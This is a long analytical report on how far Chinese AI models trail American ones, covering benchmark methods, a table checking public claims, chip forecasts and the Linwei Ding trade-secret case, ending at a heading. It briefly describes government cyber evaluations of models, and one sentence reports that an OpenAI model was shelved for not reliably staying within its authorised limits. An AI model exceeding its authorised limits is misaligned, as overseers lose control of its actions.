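CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and its stated role includes advancing American leadership in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation clearly showed that "American AI dominates". Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that commenters in a popular discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the later V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to its held-out benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI had promised to describe in detail but had still not described by May.

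But if the questions were public, developers could train on them, which would defeat the test's purpose. CAISI also says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It published its formula and the scores, and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Some of its findings favoured DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one.

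These are good answers to the charge that CAISI picked its tests after seeing the results, but they do not show that the original choice was neutral. The 2025 evaluation had already found that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber, which make up two of the five fields in the 2026 score. A government agency concerned with security does have good reason to test hacking. The best check is to compare CAISI's figure with one from an organisation that uses other tests and has no stake in the result, and Epoch's index allows that comparison.

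### From points to months

The ECI uses a statistical model much like CAISI's. Its main addition is a slope for each benchmark, since some tests separate models of similar ability better than others. Nobody assigns weights to different fields. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

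Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to estimate the lag despite this. The first measures from the release of the last American frontier model that the Chinese model has matched, and the second from the release of the next one above it. The third fits a line through the American frontier models' scores and finds when it passed the Chinese model's score.

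Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.33 in Epoch's 1 September table. Its lag is 5.3 months if counted from the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.22 and came out on 5 February. It is 4.4 months if counted from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.55 and came out on 5 March, and 5.1 months if counted from around 10 February, when Epoch's trend line passed 157.33.

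The same edition gives these lags, in months, for Kimi K3 and three earlier Chinese models:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | From last model matched | From next model above | From trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.72 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.24 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
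| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Different ways of measuring the lead give results less than a month apart for Kimi K3, but they differ by a factor of four for DeepSeek-R1. Its score fell in the wide gap between the scores of two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1, which were released three months apart. In January 2025, someone could therefore have truthfully said that China was either one month or four months behind.

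In Epoch's table, V4 Pro is eight and a half to ten and a half months behind, slightly further than on CAISI's scale, which counts against the suspicion that CAISI's tests were unfair to it. But the result depends heavily on which model represents China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, was only five to seven and a half months behind. The two models' scores are less than 2 points apart and their margins of error overlap, so it is uncertain which was better, but the choice between them changes China's estimated lag by about two to four months.

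Uncertainty about the score also matters more for Kimi K3 than the choice of route. Epoch gives the score a 90% interval from 154.74 to 159.70. On the trend line, the lower end corresponds to a lag of about seven months and the upper end to about three. Reporting that China is "5.1 months behind" therefore implies much more precision than the evidence supports.

The scores also change as Epoch adds results and refits its statistical model. In July scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.53 for Kimi K3 and a lag of 6.1 months behind the American trend. By September the score had risen by almost 2 points and the lag had fallen to 5.1 months, although Kimi K3 itself had not changed. Scores from different editions of the table are therefore not comparable.

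These lags have all been observed, but scaling01 also forecast when China would reach the current American level. It used Mythos Preview as the target, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 and scaling01 put at about 161 points. Extending the line through the best Chinese models gives a date in early March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. This is about twice the observed lag, partly because Mythos Preview was above even the American trend. A single unusually good Chinese model could make the forecast wrong.

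Every method also has the weakness of relying on release dates, because companies can use their models before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, so counting from then would add six weeks to the forecast. DeepSeek and Moonshot presumably also use their models before release, but it is not public for how long. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, comparing released models understates the American lead.

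Scaling01 thinks the ECI also understates the lead because it does not count how much computing a model uses to get its answers, and Kimi K3 is an extremely large model that reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. That would matter if both countries wanted to run millions of copies, but it matters less for judging what the best available model can do.

### Percentages

A planner cannot work out from a percentage gap between two models how much time there is. The 2.7% gap in Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's AI Index is between Claude Opus 4.6, rated 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, rated about 40 points lower. The ratings come from users' votes on the Arena website, and on this kind of scale a 40-point lead means that the American model wins about 56% of the votes between the two.

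The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same. The same calculation on CAISI's scores would make V4 Pro 37% worse than GPT-5.5. The gap was also wider in March 2026 than in February 2025, on either figure for the earlier month. The summary says that DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4% behind in February 2025, while Stanford's earlier edition put the gap that month at 1.7%.

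Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap is slightly more meaningful. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year and about 9% in May, but some of the narrowing may only reflect both models getting closer to full marks. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

The gap disappears when the test is easy enough. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of them got everything working. The main difference was cost, which was $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, $11.91 for Kimi K3 and $48.99 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The experiment doesn't measure frontier capability, but that may not matter to a small business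 that needs a website.

### Kimi K3 on different tests

Kimi K3 shows how widely the lag of a single model can vary. The day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 observed, 24 of the 35 tested vision or carrying out tasks as an agent, and none tested hacking.

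The choice of index changed scaling01's estimate of Kimi K3's lag more than the choice of route did. scaling01 put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score on the Artificial Analysis index.

The gap was much larger in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, describes joint tests by the American and British governments. One test, ExploitBench, used 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, step by step. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last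 and most serious step, running any code the attacker likes. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

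UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary and did not convert them into months. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was larger than that of other models. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so members of the public could not have got the same results from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what criminals could do with the models was therefore smaller than the gap in the models' abilities.

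The joint report also describes the scale of CAISI's scores slightly differently, with every 400 points multiplying the odds by ten, so 200 points multiply them by a little more than three. If the earlier evaluation used the same scale and rounded, GPT-5.5's odds were about fourteen times V4 Pro's rather than twelve.

UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models comes from similar tests. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran them on a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6 from February, which gives the four-month figure. On the network attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which gives the seven-month figure. UK AISI trusts the seven-month figure less, because it has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model that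 gets stuck lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't quite fit the range. It was comparable to a model five months older on the short tasks, but it did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it came out.

In 2025 UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. UK AISI probably underestimated open-weight models a little in 2026, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. But its comparison only covers models up to the level of February 2026. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded, and it warned that its results could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them. Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench suggest that it had not matched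 them by July.

### Chinese models and open-weight models

Journalists often use "Chinese" and "open-weight" interchangeably. In 2026 the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese, which is why UK AISI's figures seem to describe China. But some of China's best models are closed. At the end of March 2026 the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's table, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, was available only through an online service. American companies also release open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 scored higher than any Chinese model, open or closed. The lag of open-weight models at that time therefore depended on Meta's willingness to release its weights and was a poor measure of China's progress.

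The two lags also matter for different decisions. A bank that wants to know how soon criminals can run today's best hacking tools on their own computers needs the open-weight lag. An official deciding whether chip controls are working needs the Chinese lag. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models private, the open-weight lag would grow even if China were catching up.

Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the frontier rises 14 points a year and so needs almost seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch itself compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch evidently doesn't calculate the average lag by dividing the average gap by the frontier's rate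 of improvement. As a result, open-weight models look much closer to the frontier when the lead is given as four months than when it is given as 8 points.

### The figures at the end of 2026

In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence called the gap on LiveBench the smallest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, a gap of 28%. The reports differ because the two indexes use different tests, American companies had released stronger models, and Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, adding tests on which Chinese models did worse.

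Estimates in months changed less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and projects that tighter controls on chips and distillation might stretch the lag to nine months. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China about six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. These last two estimates are very close to Epoch's average of seven months for 2023 to 2025, but they may well rely on Epoch's index, in which case they are not independent confirmation.

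## How well have claims about the AI lead held up?

Since 2023, prominent Americans have publicly put China anywhere from three years behind the United States in AI to ahead of it. Epoch AI's capabilities index offers a rough check on these claims, because it covers the whole period. Epoch AI finds that American companies built every frontier model in those years, and that Chinese models trailed them by four to 14 months.

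### Eric Schmidt changes his mind

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired a government commission on AI, gave the longest estimates of the US lead. In 2023 or early 2024, just after a trip to China, he told TIME that the Chinese were "two to three years behind". He repeated the figure in May 2024, according to AIM's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* quotes him calling such a lead "an eternity" in his world.

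The widest gap on Epoch's index is 14 months, well short of two years. Schmidt may have had more than models in mind, or he may have meant that China would need another two or three years to reach the American level of the time, but that forecast would also have been wrong. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, scored higher on the index than any American model available in May 2024, so China needed only about eight months.

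Schmidt soon retracted the estimate. In a Bloomberg interview about his new book, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, he said "I'm now wrong" and that Chinese companies had just brought out rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". He went further at a Harvard forum in November 2024. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reported him as saying that the United States was falling behind. None of its quotations from him states that China was ahead, so that claim may be the reporters' summary. If he did mean it, his first estimate overstated the US lead by at least ten months and his second understated it by at least four.

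Schmidt credited China's progress partly to subsidies, domestic chips and plentiful electricity. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay, Qian counters that although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

### Estimates in months

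David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, gave much shorter estimates. In late January 2025, he put the lead at three to six months (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). He gave the same range that June (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters). By June 2026, he had left the White House and thought the lead was six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

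Others gave similar figures. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from a company that sells threat intelligence, estimated a gap of three to six months, mainly from ratings based on users' votes. Gülen's *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Chinese models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), senior fellow Chris McGuire put the lag at around six to eight months.

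The table compares these claims with Epoch's index. For January 2025 and from May 2026 onwards, it uses the lags of particular Chinese models released around that time. For the other dates, it uses Epoch's range or average for the whole period, which is a much looser check.

| Date | Claimed American lead | Lag on Epoch's index | Claimed lead was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or early 2024 | Schmidt: 2 to 3 years | 4 to 14 months | Too long |
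| May 2024 | Schmidt: 2 to 3 years | 4 to 14 months | Too long |
| November 2024 | Schmidt: China ahead | 4 to 14 months | Too short |
| January 2025 | Sacks: 3 to 6 months | 1 to 4 months | Slightly long |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future: 3 to 6 months | 4 to 14 months | Unclear |
| June 2025 | Sacks: 3 to 6 months | 4 to 14 months | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Hassabis: "a matter of months" | 7 months on average | Right but vague |
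| May 2026 | CAISI: about 8 months | 5 to 10 months | About right |
| June 2026 | Sacks: 6 to 9 months | 5 to 10 months | About right |
| July 2026 | Axios: lead "gone" | 4 to 5 months | Too short |
| July 2026 | McGuire: 6 to 8 months | 4 to 5 months | Slightly long |

Some claims overstated the lead and others understated it. The two largest overstatements came from Schmidt before the autumn of 2024, while the clear understatements followed impressive Chinese releases. The two estimates from mid-2025 may also have been too short. Most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, and UK AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in hacking for most of that year.

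Eleven claims are too few to show a reliable bias, especially when six come from two men. Journalists also tend to report striking claims more than dull ones. Claims may have been more accurate since 2025 partly because everyone reads the same benchmarks. For example, Sacks's range of six to nine months in June 2026 includes the eight-month figure that CAISI had published a few weeks earlier.

Forecasts are harder to score when their terms are undefined. In May 2026 Sacks warned that Chinese models would have "advanced cyber capabilities" within about six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. Two months later Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but it never completed the most serious step in a test on browser flaws. Sacks could cite the network attack as evidence that he was right,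 and a critic could respond with the browser test.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following week Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value, which Recorded Future describes as the largest such loss in American history. Headline writers called the release a "Sputnik moment".

Anyone who still believed the lead was two or three years was wrong, but much of the shock came from misreading the release. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for training, which made the enormous budgets of American companies look foolish. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had published it in a paper on V3 in December 2024, a month before the panic.

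Fortune (2025) reports that Hassabis considered the cost claims exaggerated and did not regard DeepSeek as unusually efficient. He had a reason to play down a competitor, but the V3 paper supports him on the cost. A low training cost is also weak evidence about the lead, because methods improve quickly, so a company that trains a model some months after its rivals should expect to pay less for the same ability.

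Sacks judged the release more accurately than the stock market did. He told Fox News that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He was counting from the o1 preview. The full version came out only about one month before R1.

R1 turned out to be unusually close to the frontier. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released 15 months later, were both at least five months behind on Epoch's index. R1 was therefore good evidence that people such as Schmidt had underrated China, but poor evidence that the gap was about to close.

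Recorded Future prefers to compare R1 with the "missile gap", because in both cases American leaders had poor data on a rival and the result depended on production as well as invention. The comparison is a useful warning against overreaction. But Americans had greatly overrated the Soviet Union, while the prominent error before R1 was to underrate China.

### Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was "gone" and reported that K3 had caught up with models that had defined the frontier only weeks before. K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, as scaling01 notes. If K3 had equalled them, the lag would have been about five weeks at most. On Epoch's index, the lag was more than four months, and K3 was even weaker at hacking.

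The comparison's starting point was also misleading. Axios contrasted K3 with CAISI's spring estimate that China was eight months behind. But CAISI had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6 was already closer to the frontier on Epoch's index. From K2.6 to K3, the lag shrank by half a month to two and a half months, depending on the calculation. That is a real gain for three months' work, but far less than closing an eight-month gap, and the reaction to K3 came mostly from misreading the release.

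Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). K3 fell in the ranking without becoming worse. A rank shows how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are, and one company can push a rival down several places by releasing several models. The fall was predictable, since Axios had mentioned in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

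Some of the more sober commentary was imprecise too. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind in hacking, but the published assessment gives no figure in months. His comments on cost were better supported. Axios had reported that K3 was 40% cheaper than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but McGuire pointed out that it cost more than some versions of the American flagship models and was too large to run on an ordinary computer.

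Claims about whether the lead is growing or shrinking have held up worse than claims about its size. In May 2026 CAISI concluded that the gap was widening, although The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that Artificial Analysis showed it holding fairly steady. In July UK AISI found it narrowing. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3%, as The Business Times reported, and in November Tom's Hardware warned that it might grow to nine months. Meanwhile, most estimates of the lead in months stayed between four and ten.

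The UK AISI results show how easily a trend can be exaggerated. AISI's estimate of the gap had moved from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, a technology executive said it had gone from ten months to four and predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The midpoint had fallen only from eight months to five and a half.

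### Forecasts about Chinese chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips, roughly those of 14 nanometres and below. Chips with smaller numbers have denser and usually more efficient circuits. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, was visiting China when the phone went on sale, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

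The phone was less surprising than it seemed, because analysts at TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine the year before. SMIC had used an older kind of chipmaking machine and exposed each chip several times, much as the Taiwanese company TSMC had done for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. China was therefore about five years behind on this measure, but more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow.

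Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. By May 2025, Recorded Future reports, Huawei was mass-producing 7-nanometre AI chips, although only about 40% of them reportedly worked, up from 20% a year earlier. These figures should be interpreted cautiously because some of Huawei's AI chips contained silicon that TSMC had made for an intermediary.

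In June 2025 the White House estimated that Chinese AI chips were one to two years behind American ones, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. That estimate compared the chips' quality and left out how many China could make. The forecast that Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 implies a far larger American lead.

The most advanced chips also require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. In April 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, before Fouquet spoke.

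The prototype could generate the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips in 2019. The prototype shows that China started sooner than outsiders thought, but it is still unclear when China will finish, so Fouquet could still be right.

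Epoch AI more cautiously forecast that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. It found that Chinese chips were catching up in their specifications but that their software was unstable and badly documented. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek was moving its software to Huawei's chips. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because Western chips had become harder to get.

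### What public models cannot show

All these measurements rely on models that outsiders can test. If American companies use their models privately for *a* months before release, and Chinese companies for *b* months, the lag between their private models is the public lag plus *a* minus *b*. For example, if the public lag is five months, and the Americans wait three months and the Chinese one, the private lag is seven months.

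The American delay is certainly more than zero, and for Anthropic's Mythos Preview it was at least six weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that the company shut off access to both for everyone. It suggested that American developers might become warier of showing their strongest models. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A benchmark that covers only released models would miss any progress OpenAI had made with GPT-6.1 Astra.

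Much less is known about the Chinese delay. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that China had very good unreleased models and arrogant to assume otherwise, but he offered no evidence of one. Chinese companies compete fiercely for customers and staff, which gives them strong reasons to release a model that would beat the Americans. They also have fewer people to build one in secret. Qian notes that at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. These reasons might not apply to a secret state project, but it would still need a great many chips.

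Those chips may be outside China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chinese developers have also long rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia. An estimate of computing power inside China would miss both. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly had to postpone releases when the United States tightened the rules on rented capacity, which suggests that the foreign capacity mattered.

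Public tests also reveal almost nothing about military use. An army can adapt an open-weight model, including a foreign one, without telling its developer. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama. When the Chinese and American armies can both use the same American model, China's lag in model quality is a poor guide to how far its army lags in AI.

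### What intelligence agencies have disclosed

American intelligence agencies have published very little about when they expect rivals to reach particular levels of AI capability. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told them to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and share it with CAISI and other parts of the government. It also called for them to assess regularly, with the Defense Department, how far rivals' armed forces and security services had adopted AI. The government has not released these assessments.

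In June 2026 Axios wrote that China and Japan had got closer "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". It did not name the officials it cited or describe what the agencies had forecast, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecasts were off by weeks or years. If the report is accurate, the agencies underestimated their rivals, as they had with the Soviet bomb.

The Japanese example is weak, however. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, including American ones. Its performance may show how much others can do with American technology, but an agency that expected Japan to be slow to train its own frontier model was not necessarily wrong. The same week, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", referring to when AI could cripple governments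 and businesses, not to how long the American lead would last.

Analysts outside government can work out a good deal from public evidence. Recorded Future used model scores, conference papers, patents and the budgets of Chinese research institutes, but had low confidence in its estimate of central government spending because the budgets are opaque. AI analysts can often download a rival's model and test it, which is a great advantage over those who tried to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. But a released model shows what its developer could do some months ago, and analysts still have to guess what the developer is training now.

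### Who gains from a long lead or a short one?

Sacks warned that regulation could harm the American position when he thought the lead was three to six months, when he thought it was six to nine months, and again after K3 appeared. According to AIM, Schmidt warned against premature regulation in May 2024 while claiming a lead of two to three years. If leads of three months and three years both count against regulation, the argument does not depend on the size of the lead.

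American companies have often had reasons to make China seem close. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI was seeking military work, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives both examples and argues that companies have used the race to win contracts and avoid regulation, though it accepts that some of the people involved sincerely believe in the race.

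Companies and politicians also have reasons to claim a long lead. American developers need investors to believe that their technology is hard to match, and a president gets credit for being ahead. Trump told Axios that "we're beating China by a lot". A company may therefore want to tell investors that its lead is safe while telling legislators that it is shrinking.

Chinese interests conflict as well. Four days after Bloomberg Intelligence's report, the state-run China Daily repeated the report's 3% figure in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (孙, 2026). A reputation for parity attracts customers and boosts national pride, but it also gives Washington a reason to tighten export controls. Chinese researchers who want more chips may prefer to stress how far behind they are. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance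 of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

Qian thinks fear explains more than self-interest does. Benchmarks have consistently put China months behind, yet Americans still describe it as about to win, partly because they mistake the Chinese government's plans for achievements. In 2017, for instance, China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, but in 2025 Recorded Future judged that it was unlikely to do so by then.

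## What has been taken from American AI developers?

A Google engineer copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers. Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government say Chinese companies have collected the answers of American models on an enormous scale to train their own. These are the best-documented losses. A state stealing the weights of a frontier model would shorten the American lead most abruptly, but no developer or government has publicly confirmed such a theft.

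### What a thief would get

Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and doesn't need to train it, as they would if they had stolen only its design. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. The owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing.

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. A few servers can run one copy, but serving a whole country takes many thousands of chips, and China is short of them. A stolen model would therefore be most useful for work that a limited number of copies can do, such as searching for security flaws in software.

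Weights also lose their value much faster than most blueprints. The design of the first plutonium bomb would still work today. A stolen AI model would also keep working, but the thief's own models would soon be as good. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, so a Chinese company that stole a new American model on its release day and only ran it would gain about seven months. The company would not have learned how to train the next model, but the benefit could last longer if it used the stolen one to produce training data or to help its researchers.

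Algorithmic secrets would help with that. They include training methods, ways of preparing data, and knowledge of which experiments failed. If a secret method lets a developer reach the same performance with half the computing, stealing it helps a rival short of chips as much as doubling the number of chips it can use for training. The benefit carries over to later models until something better replaces the method. Some of these secrets are simple enough for an engineer to remember, so they can also spread when people change jobs. Others are hard to use without tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing the work. Hardware secrets, such as chip designs, take longer to be useful because someone still has to manufacture the chips.

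Model outputs are the easiest to obtain, since developers sell them to customers. A single answer reveals very little, but a company can train its own model on millions of answers to imitate particular skills, if that model is already fairly capable.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to his personal account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

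He took secrets about the machines that train large models. The files described Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the trade secrets the Department of Justice describes were model weights.

Reports differ on how much he took because they count different things. The Department of Justice refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) gives a total of about 14,000 pages, and Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the trial concerned 105 documents.

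While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a Chinese government programme to attract skilled people. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him seem to be in the office while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

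In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of this for the period when Ding was copying the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

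The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The federal guidelines range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for such a brazen theft. The guidelines tie sentences for theft largely to financial loss, so the low range suggests the court found little loss it could measure.

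MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and that he was appealing.

The case therefore proves that Ding stole the material, but not that he stole it for the Chinese state or that the theft sped up China's AI progress. Ding's lawyers argued that nobody had shown any commercial use of the material, and that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents. The second argument did not persuade the jury, but it should worry Google, because documents that thousands of people can read are hard to keep secret.

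Ding started copying files in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him 22 months later, in March 2024. That delay is about three times as long as China's average lag. If a more capable thief had taken something that shortened the American lead, the public might have learned of it only after the lead was gone.

Rival American companies may also benefit from stolen secrets. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. If such files reached a rival, they would shorten one American company's lead over another but leave the American lead over China unchanged.

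### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

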